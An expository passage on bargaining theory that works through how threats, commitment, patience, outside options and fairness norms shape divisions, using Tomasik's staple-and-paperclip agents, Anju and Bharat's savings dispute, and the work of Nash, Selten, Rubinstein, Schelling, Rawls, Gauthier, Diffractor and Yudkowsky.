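Utility isn't strictly transferable in Tomasik's example, because neither agent wants the other's product. But the frontier is straight, so the coco formula still works if one paperclip counts as two staples, as in the earlier calculation for k = 0.5. Every deal with full nesting is then worth 2 in total, measured in staples. Each side starts with half of this total, or 1, and the staple side adds half the difference between its fallback and the paperclip side's.

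Suppose first that the staple side has only one choice to make if talks fail, which is whether to nest paperclips in its staples anyway. Nesting would cost it nothing. Its own fallback is 1/3 in either case, but the paperclip side's is 5/6 of a unit of paperclips with nesting and 2/3 without. The staple side does better by threatening to withhold the nesting. The paperclip side's fallback is then worth 4/3 in staples, and the staple side gets

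1 + ½ × (1/3 − 4/3) = 1/2.

This leaves the paperclip side with 3/4 of a unit of paperclips, as in the earlier Nash calculation. But the staple side now chooses the fallback without nesting because it leads to a better bargain.

Now suppose that the staple side could also destroy 1/4 of a unit of paperclips at no cost to itself. The paperclip side's fallback falls to 5/12 of a unit, worth 5/6 in staples, and the staple side gets

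1 + ½ × (1/3 − 5/6) = 3/4.

The paperclip side ends up with 5/8 of a unit of paperclips, less than the 2/3 it could have expected from a fight before the staple side could bargain with either nesting or destruction. Nesting has made the pie larger, but the staple side takes more than the whole gain.

| What the staple side would do without a deal | Staple side's fallback | Paperclip side's fallback | Staples after a deal | Paperclips after a deal |
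|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest paperclips anyway | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| Withhold nesting | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Withhold nesting and destroy 1/4 unit of paperclips | 1/3 | 5/12 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| The same, but lose all its own staples as well | 0 | 5/12 | 7/12 | 17/24 |

In the last row, the staple side could destroy the paperclips only by giving up every staple it could otherwise expect. Threatening to do so would still get it 7/12, more than the 1/2 it gets by withholding alone. If it carried out the threat, it would lose 1/3 of a unit of staples and the paperclip side would lose the equivalent of 1/2.

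The formula treats withholding and destroying the same way. Withholding the nesting takes 1/6 of a unit away from the paperclip side's fallback and moves 1/6 of the matter to staples. Destroying 1/4 of a unit moves another 1/4 of the matter. In general, if the staple side can destroy d units of paperclips at no loss to itself, it gets 1/2 + d of the matter, reaching all of it at d = 1/2. The paperclip side falls below its original 2/3 once d exceeds 1/6.

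The ability to destroy can also give a side leverage when the pie isn't growing. Without nesting or threats, the staple side gets 1/3 of the matter. If it could destroy 1/4 of a unit of paperclips, it would get 11/24. The only surplus in that bargain is the damage that the agreement avoids.

### Stubborn bargainers in repeated play

Nash's game lasts for a single round, but most real disputes go on for some time, and the parties can hurt each other in the meantime. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) studied two players who each make an offer and choose an action in every period until one accepts the other's offer, which then becomes a binding contract for the rest of the game. If both players are certain that the other is rational, almost any efficient split can be an equilibrium.

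Abreu and Pearce added a small chance that each player is stubborn. In the simplest version of the model, a stubborn player makes the same demand and takes the same action in every period, and never accepts less. One of the several kinds of stubborn player demands the share that Nash's theory predicts and takes the action that serves as the threat in that theory. A rational player can imitate any of these kinds. As the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, both players' payoffs approach those of Nash's variable-threat solution. Each player can secure almost that much by imitating the stubborn player who follows Nash's theory. Because the two payoffs are on the frontier, neither player can get more unless the other gets less.

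Suppose Anju and Bharat face the same decision about their savings every year, and that until they agree, Anju can file her $20 complaint each year and cost Bharat $100. With this threat, Nash's solution gives her $240 a year and him $510. She demands $240 and files the complaints while she waits. Bharat holds out for $530, which would leave her with $220. Each year of delay costs Bharat $210, because he gets $300 when he could accept $510. It costs Anju $190, because she gets $30 when she could accept $220.

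Each of them keeps waiting only because the other might give in. Bharat loses more by waiting, so he will wait only if a rational Anju would be giving in at a faster rate than a rational Bharat. The faster a rational Anju would give in, the more strongly her holding out suggests that she is stubborn, so her reputation for stubbornness grows faster than his. In equilibrium, both reputations have to reach certainty at the same moment, which can happen only if Bharat makes up for his reputation's slower growth by giving in at the very start with some probability. When stubborn people are rare, both reputations start far from certainty, and this probability is close to 1.

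Anju needs to follow both parts of Nash's advice. If she demanded $240 without filing the complaints, she would be the one to give in, because delay would cost her $170 a year and Bharat only $110. She would also lose if she filed the complaints but demanded too much. For example, if she demanded $260 and Bharat asked for $510, delay would cost her $210 a year and him $190.

Abreu and Pearce found that their main result also holds when stubborn players follow more complicated strategies, such as changing their demands over time or reacting to the other player. In a later article, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), they developed a suggestion that Nash had made but not pursued for choosing among the equilibria of his 1953 game. They applied the same reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where they consider enforcing threats much less of a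 problem than in Nash's single round.

The 2007 result assumes that stubborn players announce at the start which kind they are, so the other player never confuses one kind with another. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, dropped this assumption and added softer players, who at first make the same demand as the tough ones but may give in later. A player who meets an apparently tough opponent then has a reason to wait in case the opponent is soft, so imitating a tough player becomes less profitable. In one of Wolitzky's examples, two players can share a total of 2, and Nash's solution gives each of them 1. If only a tenth of stubborn players are really tough, a player's share in equilibrium can be anything between 0.1 and 1.9. Stubbornness can therefore push a long dispute towards Nash's split, but whether it does depends on which kinds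 of stubborn player the parties expect to meet.

### The reward for inventing harms

In the vendors' case, the view that every threat counts gives a result few people would object to, but *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022) describes a much less attractive one. Suppose you acquire an option that you don't care about but that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid. The coco value then entitles you to an extra $500, even though the option produces nothing and you never use it. Diffractor compares this to owning the torture curse from the Harry Potter novels and being able to collect money from everyone who is afraid of it.

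The rule therefore rewards people, including the victims of threats, for inventing new ways to hurt each other. After the staple side learns to destroy 1/4 of a unit of paperclips, the paperclip side could win back half of its loss by learning to destroy 1/4 of a unit of staples, which would raise it from 5/8 to 11/16. Both sides would then be putting effort into weapons that neither intends to use, and they could make no more staples or paperclips than before.

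To avoid this result, one has to reject at least one of the axioms behind the coco value. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, list five:

- The two sides' values add up to the largest total they can achieve.
- If one side's payoff is larger than the other's in every outcome, its value is larger too.
- Adding a fixed amount to all of a side's payoffs adds the same amount to its value.
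- A new action that is equivalent to a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
- A new action never lowers the value of the side that gains it.

Diffractor identifies the last axiom as the one to reject. The proof that the coco value is the only solution that fits all five axioms relies heavily on it. Suppose the payoffs are shifted so that both sides' coco values are zero, and side 2 is given a button that pays both sides zero whatever side 1 does. By the last axiom, the button can't make side 2 worse off, and since the largest total is still zero, it can't make side 1 better off. Removing all of side 1's actions except its optimal threat can't make side 1 better off either. In the game that remains, side 1 does at least as well as side 2 whatever side 2 does, so its value must be at least as high as side 2's. Because of the button, the largest total is still zero, so side 1's value is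 at least zero. Since neither change could have helped side 1, its value in the original game was also at least zero. The same argument applies to side 2, so both values must be exactly zero.

Diffractor objects to the step that takes away side 1's other actions. You might well pay a person who, through no fault of their own, could do nothing except harm you, but that doesn't mean you would pay someone who could just as easily leave you alone. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver whose car has never had a steering wheel can expect any sensible opponent to swerve. If someone fits a steering wheel, the extra option leaves the driver worse off, because the opponent will start to demand that this driver swerve some of the time.

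Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with an example about two neighbours who share a lawn. Whoever waters it gets a benefit of 1, and the other gets 5. The coco value is 3 for each, so one waters the lawn and receives 2 from the other. If one neighbour's sprinkler then broke and the rule gave that neighbour the full 5, because the other would water the lawn anyway, both would have a reason to break their own sprinklers first. Rejecting the axiom may therefore let people profit from disabling themselves. With the axiom, nobody can gain by giving up options, but people can profit from acquiring ways to do harm.

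However, Kalai and Kalai accept that the coco value may be unnatural in other settings. The same payoffs could describe a lawn that one neighbour owns and the other only enjoys looking at. It may then seem unfair for the owner to demand payment for watering her own grass, and payoffs of 1 and 5 may be more reasonable. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the payoffs and ignores who owns the lawn.

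One reply to Diffractor, in the comments on the post, is that being locked into a threat is not so strange, because agents can choose their own policies, including driving straight ahead no matter what. Another reply is that the solution describes leverage without approving of it. This fits Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* (2021), where they present their extension of the value to any number of players as an evaluation of the economic worth of each player's position. In the working-paper version, they state openly that this worth includes a player's ability to inflict losses on others, minus an allowance for the losses that "spoilers" inflict on themselves. Similarly, an appraiser might count a company's power to ruin a supplier as part of its value without thinking that the company ought to have that power.

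The reply works for anyone who wants to know what a position is worth, but if people expect bargains to follow the formula, they still have an incentive to acquire new weapons, whether or not the theorist approves. The reply also does little for an arbitrator, who helps enforce the threat by ordering the $500 payment. Kalai and Kalai address much of their paper to arbitrators who want an efficient and fair outcome, and they do not try to interpret the coco value as a description of how people behave. Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, a rule under which a player gains nothing from being able to harm others without loss to itself.

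The value is also accurate as a description only if the other side believes the threat. The $1,000 option is easy to believe because its owner loses nothing by using it. It is harder to believe that the staple side would give up all its staples to destroy a quarter of a unit of paperclips after the paperclip side had refused to pay.

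## The view that only threats worth carrying out count

In Nash's 1953 game, if the two sides' demands clash, both must carry out their threats, even if both would by then prefer not to. Other game theorists let a threatener change its mind. In their view, a threat affects the bargain only if its maker would still want to carry it out after a refusal.

### Selten's test

Reinhard Selten introduced the standard version of this test in 1965. It relies on subgames, where a subgame is everything that remains of a game after a particular series of moves. In a Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, Selten (1994) defined an equilibrium as subgame perfect if the players' plans also form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach.

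Suppose Anju demands $400 of the $750 and threatens to file her complaint if Bharat refuses. If he accepts, she gets $400 and he gets $350. If he refuses and she files, they get $30 and $300. If he refuses and she does nothing, they deposit their money separately and get $50 and $400.

Bharat could plan to accept while Anju plans to file if he refuses. These plans are an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, because Bharat would lose $50 by refusing, and Anju's plan costs her nothing when she never has to act on it. But after a refusal, only Anju has a choice left, and she would get $30 by filing and $50 by not filing. The plans therefore fail Selten's test. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, Bharat refuses because he knows Anju would not file.

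Selten later found that the definition did not resolve every difficulty with the parts of a game that play never reaches. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he introduced a new concept and called his earlier use of "perfect" premature. The original test is enough for simple games like Anju's.

Some of the threats in Nash's theory are worth carrying out. The hot-dog vendors, for example, would both go to the beach anyway. The mineral-water sellers' threats to flood the market aren't worth carrying out, since either seller could earn more by selling less. Excluding these threats doesn't change their bargain, because they split the profit equally either way. In Treutlein's example, however, the threatener would have to lower its own payoff to hurt the other player. Without this threat, each player gets 4, instead of 4.75 for the threatener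 and 2.5 for the other. The staple side likewise gains nothing by threatening to give up all its staples to destroy some paperclips.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) point out in their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that Nash's conclusions are meaningful only if the threats are conditional commitments. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Bolt and Houba (1998) modelled the bargaining as a series of offers with some risk of breakdown, both with and without commitment. Their results matched the standard ones only when they made additional assumptions, which they concluded were already implicit in the standard analysis.

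### How to bind oneself

Selten's test takes the threatener's options as given, but people can change their options in advance. Anju could leave $50 with a friend and agree to forfeit it if Bharat refuses and she doesn't file. After a refusal, she would get $30 by filing and nothing by backing down, so her threat would pass the test. Any forfeit above $20 would be enough.

Schelling noticed that the other side can undo such an arrangement by bargaining with the third party. The friend expects to collect nothing, because Anju would rather file than lose her $50. Bharat could therefore refuse her demand and pay the friend a few dollars to cancel the forfeit. Anju could guard against this by making the same agreement with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much.

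A bargainer can back its position with its reputation instead of money. A union that deals with several employers can insist on its demand because a concession to one would weaken its position with the others. This works only if outsiders can see both the original demand and the final settlement, so an employer may try to keep the talks secret. When the same two parties will bargain again, each can stake its reputation with the other, because a side that gives in now can expect the other to press harder next time.

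A party can also delegate the decision. An agent with fixed instructions can't make concessions, provided nobody can change the instructions in time. Schelling suggests that union leaders may do something similar when they expect an offer of $1.60 an hour and persuade their members that the company could pay $2. If the members then refuse to accept less, management knows that the leaders can no longer prevent a strike. The party could instead assign the threat to someone whose pay depends on carrying it out and who suffers none of the resulting losses.

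Other commitments remove the option of backing down. A driver who is going too fast to stop leaves it to the other driver to avoid a crash. A small force of troops that cannot retreat makes full resistance more likely, even if it could not win alone.

Schelling also describes threats that leave something to chance. If a passenger in a rowing boat threatens to drown everyone unless someone else rows, nobody will believe it. But the passenger can start rocking the boat. Each moment of rocking carries a small risk of capsizing that nobody in the boat fully controls, and the passenger may be willing to take that risk because it doesn't mean choosing certain disaster. The others then have a reason to row before the risk adds up.

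The intended victim can also defend against a threat, but only before the other side commits to it. One defence is to be unreachable, so that the threat cannot be delivered. Another is to become unable to comply. If a police officer writes a car's registration number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver, the officer can no longer give in to threats, so the driver has no reason to make any. Both sides may also commit themselves to incompatible demands.

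Commitments are hard to make in practice, as many of Schelling's examples show. Binmore and colleagues share this scepticism, and in most of the models they survey, nobody can make a binding threat.

### Alternating offers

If nobody can make binding threats, the split may depend on how much each side minds waiting. Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known model of this kind in 1982. Player 1 proposes a division of a pie of size 1. Player 2 either accepts or makes a counteroffer one period later. They take turns making offers until one of them accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Neither has to stand by an earlier offer, and both get nothing if they never agree.

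Each player has a discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of receiving one unit a period from now. It lies between 0 and 1, and a more patient player has a higher δ.

Almost any division can be an ordinary equilibrium of this game. Suppose player 2 vows to refuse anything below 0.8. If player 1 believes this, its best offer is 0.8. But suppose player 1 offers 0.75 instead, and player 2's discount factor is 0.9. Even a certain 0.8 in the next period would be worth only 0.72 to player 2 today. Player 2 does better to accept 0.75, so the vow fails Selten's test.

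Only one division passes. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when it makes the offer, and let y be the share that player 2 keeps when it makes the offer. Neither player offers more than it has to, so each offer is worth exactly as much to the other player as waiting a period and making the next offer:

1 − x = δ₂y

1 − y = δ₁x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

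Player 1 proposes this division at once and player 2 accepts. If their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8, player 1 gets about 0.71 and player 2 about 0.29.

Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that no other division is possible. Let m be the least that player 1 could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when it makes the first offer. Player 1 will refuse anything worth less than δ₁m, so player 2 can't keep more than 1 − δ₁m when it is player 2's turn to offer. Player 2 will therefore accept anything above δ₂(1 − δ₁m) today. This means that m is at least 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁m), which rearranges to

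m ≥ (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

The same argument shows that player 1 could get no more than this amount, so the least and the most player 1 could get are equal.

If both players have the same discount factor δ, player 1 gets 1/(1 + δ), which is about 0.53 when δ is 0.9 and about 0.503 when δ is 0.99. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the split becomes equal, as in Nash's solution. If the players' discount rates, r₁ and r₂, differ, player 1's share instead approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂). Someone who discounts the future at 5% a year therefore gets two thirds of the pie when bargaining with someone who discounts it at 10%.

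The result depends on the form of the cost of delay. If each player instead pays a fixed amount for every period of delay, player 1 gets the whole pie if its cost is even slightly lower than player 2's. If player 1's cost is higher, it gets only an amount equal to player 2's cost. The result can also depend on how finely the pie can be divided. If the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and both have the same discount factor above 0.99, any division can again be an equilibrium.

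### Outside options

An outside option is what a party gets by leaving the talks for good. Economists have often treated it as the fallback, so that its owner gets that amount plus half the surplus. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) called this naive. They argued that an outside option doesn't affect the deal unless a bargainer would otherwise take it, and their experiment supported this prediction.

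Suppose two equally patient players are dividing a pie of size 1 and can make offers quickly, and one of them could leave and get 0.4 elsewhere. Staying in the talks is worth 0.5 to that player, so a threat to leave fails Selten's test and each player gets 0.5. If the 0.4 were a fallback instead, that player would get 0.4 plus half of the remaining 0.6, or 0.7.

A player who could get 0.6 elsewhere can credibly threaten to leave. But the other player needs to offer only 0.6 to remove the reason for leaving, so the player with the outside option gets 0.6 rather than the 0.8 they would get if it served as a fallback.

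| What one player could get without a deal | Share if it is an outside option | Share if it is a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Income a party receives during the talks is a fallback, because it makes waiting less costly. In the earlier wage dispute over $1,000 a day, workers who could earn $300 in other jobs during a strike got a wage of $650. If they could earn the $300 only by quitting for good, the wage would be $500, the same as if they had no other jobs available.

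A fallback can also be what the parties would get if the talks collapsed by accident. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a model in which players dislike delay with one in which they fear a breakdown because any refusal might end the talks. As the risk of breakdown after each refusal becomes very small, the split in the second model approaches Nash's solution, with the payoffs after a breakdown as the fallbacks.

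If Anju and Bharat's money earns nothing while they talk, and depositing it separately would lock it up for the year, the $50 and $400 they could earn alone are outside options. An equal split of the $750 would give each of them $375, but Bharat could earn $400 alone, so he gets $400 and Anju gets $350. When the same amounts were fallbacks, Bharat got $550 and Anju got $200.

The principle depends on when the players can leave. In the version above, a player can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other player always has a last chance to match the outside option. Shaked (1987) modeled markets where traders make quick deals by telephone and can leave as soon as the other side refuses. This model has several equilibria, and the threat to leave is credible in some of them. Binmore and colleagues also worried that Harsanyi and Selten had reached very different conclusions about outside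 options with a somewhat different model.

### Fighting as an outside option

Tomasik doesn't specify what the staple and paperclip sides do while they negotiate. The earlier Nash calculation used the expected result of a fight as the fallback, which was 1/3 of a unit of staples for one side and 2/3 of a unit of paperclips for the other. The following calculation, again not from Tomasik's essay, instead assumes that neither side produces anything until they agree, and that a fight happens only if one side chooses to start it. The fallbacks are then zero and fighting is an outside option. The calculation also assumes that the two sides are equally patient and can make offers quickly.

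At k = 0.5, every deal with full nesting is worth 2 in total, measured in staples. If neither side could fight, each would get half of this. All the matter would become staples, and the paperclip side would have the half unit of paperclips inside them. But the paperclip side can expect 2/3 of a unit from a fight, so it would reject this deal and start one. The staple side therefore has to offer it 2/3 of a unit, but no more. With s as the share of matter that goes to staples,

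1 − s/2 = 2/3, so s = 2/3.

The staple side gets 2/3 of a unit of staples, twice what it could expect from a fight.

| How fighting enters the bargain | Staples | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| As the fallback | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| As an outside option | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Not at all | 1 | 1/2 |

In the Nash solution, the paperclip side gets what it expects from a fight plus half the surplus. Here, its power only sets a minimum on what it gets. Once the staple side has offered 2/3 of a unit, the paperclip side can't get more by fighting, and it loses as much from delay as the staple side does. The whole gain from nesting therefore goes to the staple side, although the paperclip side is twice as powerful.

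A risk of accidental war would help the paperclip side. Binmore and colleagues give a rule for combining this risk with impatience. If talks collapse into fighting at a rate λ per year and both sides discount the future at a rate r, the fallback is the expected result of a fight multiplied by λ/(λ + r). In this example, the paperclip side gets more than 2/3 only if λ is more than twice r. If λ is four times r, the staple side gets 0.6 and the paperclip side gets 0.7.

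### Would the staple side withhold nesting?

These calculations all assume that the staple side would not nest paperclips in its staples after winning a fight. If it would, the paperclip side could expect 5/6 of a unit from a fight instead of 2/3. Under Selten's test, whether the staple side would nest them depends on how much it would lose by doing so.

If nesting leaves the staple side any worse off, its refusal to nest is credible, because it would rather not nest unless it gets something in return. But a larger loss leaves less to bargain over. If nesting uses up a tenth of the staples and fighting is the fallback, the Nash solution gives the staple side about 0.47 and the paperclip side about 0.74, both slightly less than if nesting used up none. If nesting used up half, no deal could benefit both sides.

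If the staple side loses nothing by nesting, it has no reason to prefer either nesting or withholding. Both choices pass Selten's test, as does any random mixture of them, so the result depends on what the paperclip side expects.

| What the staple side would do after winning a fight | Staples and paperclips if fighting is the fallback | Staples and paperclips if fighting is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
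| Withhold nesting | 1/2 and 3/4 | 2/3 and 2/3 |
| Nest with a 50% chance | 5/12 and 19/24 | 1/2 and 3/4 |
| Always nest | 1/3 and 5/6 | 1/3 and 5/6 |

The test is equally inconclusive about the staple side's option to destroy paperclips without losing anything itself. In both cases, even a very weak preference either way would decide the result.

Suppose the staple side mildly likes paperclips, though not enough to give up any staples for them. After winning a fight, it would nest as many as it could. The paperclip side knows this and has no reason to offer anything in exchange for nesting, so the result is the one in the bottom row of the table. The staple side would get more staples if it didn't care about paperclips at all, or if it could convince the paperclip side that it didn't.

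The staple side could try to commit itself. Destroying the nesting design would make the refusal credible but leave the staple side with nothing to offer. It would do better to give the only copy to a third party, with instructions to release it only after a deal. This has the same weakness as Anju's agreement with her friend. If the two sides fought and the staple side won some matter, both sides would want the third party to release the design and could offer to pay for it.

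If the staple side is already making staples, it must also decide in each period before the talks end whether to nest paperclips in them. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, extended Rubinstein's model to cases where the players' actions determine their payoffs while they disagree. They showed that such a model can have several perfect equilibria, so Selten's test may no longer be enough to pick out a single split.

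### Costly threats and reputation

A threat that is too costly to carry out in a single bargain may be worth carrying out if the bargainers will meet again. Suppose Anju and Bharat negotiate every year. If Anju files her complaint once, at a cost of $20, and this convinces Bharat to give her $240 a year instead of $200, she recovers the $20 the following year.

However, this reasoning fails if both know which year will be their last. In that year, Anju has no future bargains to protect, so she won't file. Bharat knows this, so nothing she does the year before can change what he expects her to do in the last year. She therefore has no reason to file that year either, and the same argument applies to every earlier year.

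Selten presented this problem in 1978 with a chain store that faces possible local competitors in a series of markets. In the only perfect equilibrium, the store never starts a price war, even though fighting an early competitor might seem a good way to scare off the rest. Trockel explains in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* that Kreps and Wilson, and also Milgrom and Roberts, showed in 1982 that fighting early competitors can be rational when competitors lack some information about the store, because it builds a reputation that keeps later ones away. The stubborn bargainers that Abreu and Pearce studied work in a similar way.

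Threats that would hurt the person who carries them out can also be credible in a relationship without a known end. Selten noted that repeated games, especially those without a fixed limit, may have many more subgame-perfect equilibria than a single round. Anju might file her complaint every time Bharat refused, because backing down once would lead him to refuse in every later year. Even a known end may affect real people less than it should in theory. Selten and Stoecker (1986) found that experienced players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by cheating, cooperated until shortly before the final round, although the theory predicts that they would cheat from the start.

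A defender of Selten's test can reply that a reputation makes a threat credible only if the reputation is worth more than the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. The threatener must have future bargains to make, and the people it will bargain with must be able to find out whether it carried out the threat. An insurance company meets both conditions, but a private driver after a single accident usually doesn't.

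Tomasik's two agents bargain only once, because they are dividing everything that either could ever reach. If the staple side gave up all its staples to punish the paperclip side, it would have no later bargain in which to benefit from its reputation for carrying out threats. If they divided the matter one galaxy at a time, the staple side could gain more in later bargains than it lost by punishing early, but its reputation would help it less as fewer galaxies remained.

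## The view that threats should earn nothing

Suppose the staple side could threaten to destroy paperclips. Nash's theory counts this threat in full, and Selten's test doesn't rule it out if the staple side would lose nothing by carrying it out. Some philosophers and game theorists think the threat should still earn the staple side nothing. Their moral argument is that a fair division can't depend on who is better placed to hurt whom. Their strategic argument is that anyone who rewards threats gives others a reason to make them.

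### The pianist and the trumpeter

The moral argument began as a reply to the philosopher Braithwaite (1955), who used game theory to work out a fair division in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. He imagined two neighbours who disturb each other with their music. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. The table shows how much each man values the four possible outcomes of an evening, from 0 for his worst to 1 for his best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) takes these numbers from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's restatement of the problem.

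| Who plays | Value to Luke | Value to Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke only | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1/9 |

Each man would rather have just one of them play, whoever it is, than have silence or both playing at once. They therefore gain by taking turns, but they must decide how many evenings each should get. Braithwaite proposed 17 for Luke and 26 for Matthew out of every 43.

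To reach it, Braithwaite needed a common unit for the two men's gains. Suppes (1958) explains in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* how he chose one. Without an agreement, each man could play cautiously, guaranteeing himself as much as possible whatever his neighbour did, or play hostilely, holding his neighbour's payoff as low as possible. Braithwaite assumed that Luke and Matthew would gain equally by switching from cautious to hostile play while the other stayed cautious. With the numbers in the table, this means multiplying Luke's values by 5 and Matthew's by 6.

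Braithwaite then followed a method of Raiffa's, in which each man first tries to get as far ahead of the other as he can. Each does this best by playing every evening. The arbitrator starts from that noisy outcome and has the men take turns so that both gain equally in the common unit. If Luke plays on 17 evenings out of 43, each gains about 3.5 units. The coco value applies the same reasoning to payoffs in money.

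Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less. If the talks fail and both men play, Luke gets his worst outcome, but Matthew still prefers the noise to silence. If Matthew instead shared Luke's attitude and valued silence at 1/9 and the noise at 0, Braithwaite's method would give Luke 21 evenings and Matthew 22.

Other rules that use the same noise as their starting point also favour Matthew. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, Nash's solution gives Luke only one evening in 14. The philosopher David Gauthier defends a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain, which gives Luke 4 evenings in 11.

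Suppes admired Braithwaite's attempt but thought the choice of unit needed a better defence. Braithwaite had justified it almost entirely by geometry, which might not persuade either musician to accept the arbitrator's advice.

### A fair starting point

The philosopher John Rawls raised a deeper objection in *Justice as Fairness* (1958), where he changed the instruments. Suppose Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke is playing the violin at the same time. Luke then has nothing to offer him in return for some quiet, so on Braithwaite's analysis it would be fair for Matthew to play whenever he likes. Rawls replied that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness".

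Braithwaite took the two men's preferences and circumstances as given and asked what bargain would follow. Rawls objected that such a calculation cannot show what is fair unless the bargain starts from a morally acceptable position. In a footnote to *A Theory of Justice*, he adds that the economist Amartya Sen found the same fault in Nash's 1950 solution.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) compares division by threat advantage to trial by combat. A fight settles which claim wins, but people adopt principles of justice so that force and cunning will not decide. Rawls's alternative is the original position, an imagined meeting at which people choose principles without knowing their place in society, their talents or their tastes. Someone who doesn't know whether he will be Luke or Matthew can't design a rule to favor himself.

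Rawls's argument rules out much more than threats. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls also rejects political power, wealth and native endowments as a basis for political justice. Applied to Tomasik's example, the argument would exclude both the staple side's power to destroy paperclips and the paperclip side's two-to-one advantage in a fight.

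Rawls did not deny that threats work. In the 1958 article, he accepted game theory as an analysis of how rational egoists without morals might behave, and how people sometimes do. His argument therefore applies to an arbitrator, or to people who want their institutions to be fair. It gives Matthew no reason to accept fewer evenings if he cares only about playing his trumpet.

According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to show both what rational people would agree to and why they would keep their word. Gauthier has them bargain but restricts where the bargaining can start. His proviso, adapted from John Locke, forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Someone's position is worsened if they end up worse off than they would have been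 had the two never interacted.

Under this proviso, Anju can't change the split by threatening to complain to the bank. Bharat would earn $400 if he had never met her, so she isn't allowed to bargain from a fallback in which her complaint cuts his earnings to $300. She gets $200 instead of the $240 that the threat would bring.

Gauthier also gives a practical reason for the proviso. He imagines masters who free their slaves in return for continued service, so that both can share what the masters used to spend on coercion. But the freed slaves have no reason to go on serving. Once a threat is gone, people will not willingly keep an agreement that made sense only because of it.

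The proviso is harder to apply when two sides want the same thing. The paperclip side and the staple side could each have all the matter if the other didn't exist, so a bargain can't start by giving each what it would have had alone. Matthew's trumpet is also a difficult case, because if he would play every night even with an empty flat next door, he is not benefiting from the harm he does to Luke.

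### Refusing unfair offers

The strategic argument can appeal to egoists as well. If a person is known to accept bad deals, others have no reason to offer good ones. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with a four-round prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always cheat. One program offers to cooperate in three rounds and cheat in one, provided the other always cooperates. This would give it 14 and the other program 9.

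The other program would get 1 more by accepting than by cheating throughout. But if its code shows that it would accept, it will never be offered the deal at 12 each. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and decision theorist, therefore proposes that in such cases an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than its own.

This leaves room for honest disagreement. Suppose one program thinks 12 each is fair, and the other thinks it deserves 13 and its partner 11. They might settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Both do better than 8, and neither has gained from a self-serving idea of fairness.

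Yudkowsky later gave the rule a simpler form in a work of fiction, using the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates the rule with round numbers. If an even split of $100 is fair and the proposer wants to keep $60, the responder should accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer can then expect slightly less than $60 × 5/6 = $50, so demanding $60 earns less on average than offering an even split.

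If a proposer whose fair share is F demands a larger amount D, the responder accepts with a probability just under F/D.

| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Certain | $50 | $50 |
| $60 | Just under 5/6 | Just under $50 | About $33 |
| $80 | Just under 5/8 | Just under $50 | About $12.50 |
| $90 | Just under 5/9 | Just under $50 | About $5.60 |

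The responder subtracts a little more from the probability of accepting greedier demands, so that the proposer does slightly worse by asking for $80 than by asking for $60. Refusing all unfair demands would also discourage them, but the responder would then get nothing from a proposer who honestly thought $60 was fair. With the random rule, the two still reach a deal about five times in six.

The same method works against threats. Suppose Anju demands $240 and says she will file her complaint if Bharat refuses, but he considers $200 fair. If he refuses, she can still get $50 by depositing her money alone, so he has to take this into account. He should accept with a probability p that satisfies

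240p + 50(1 − p) < 200,

which means any p below about 0.79. It makes no difference whether Anju has bound herself to the demand. If Bharat's answer depends only on what she asks for, she does better to ask for $200 from the start.

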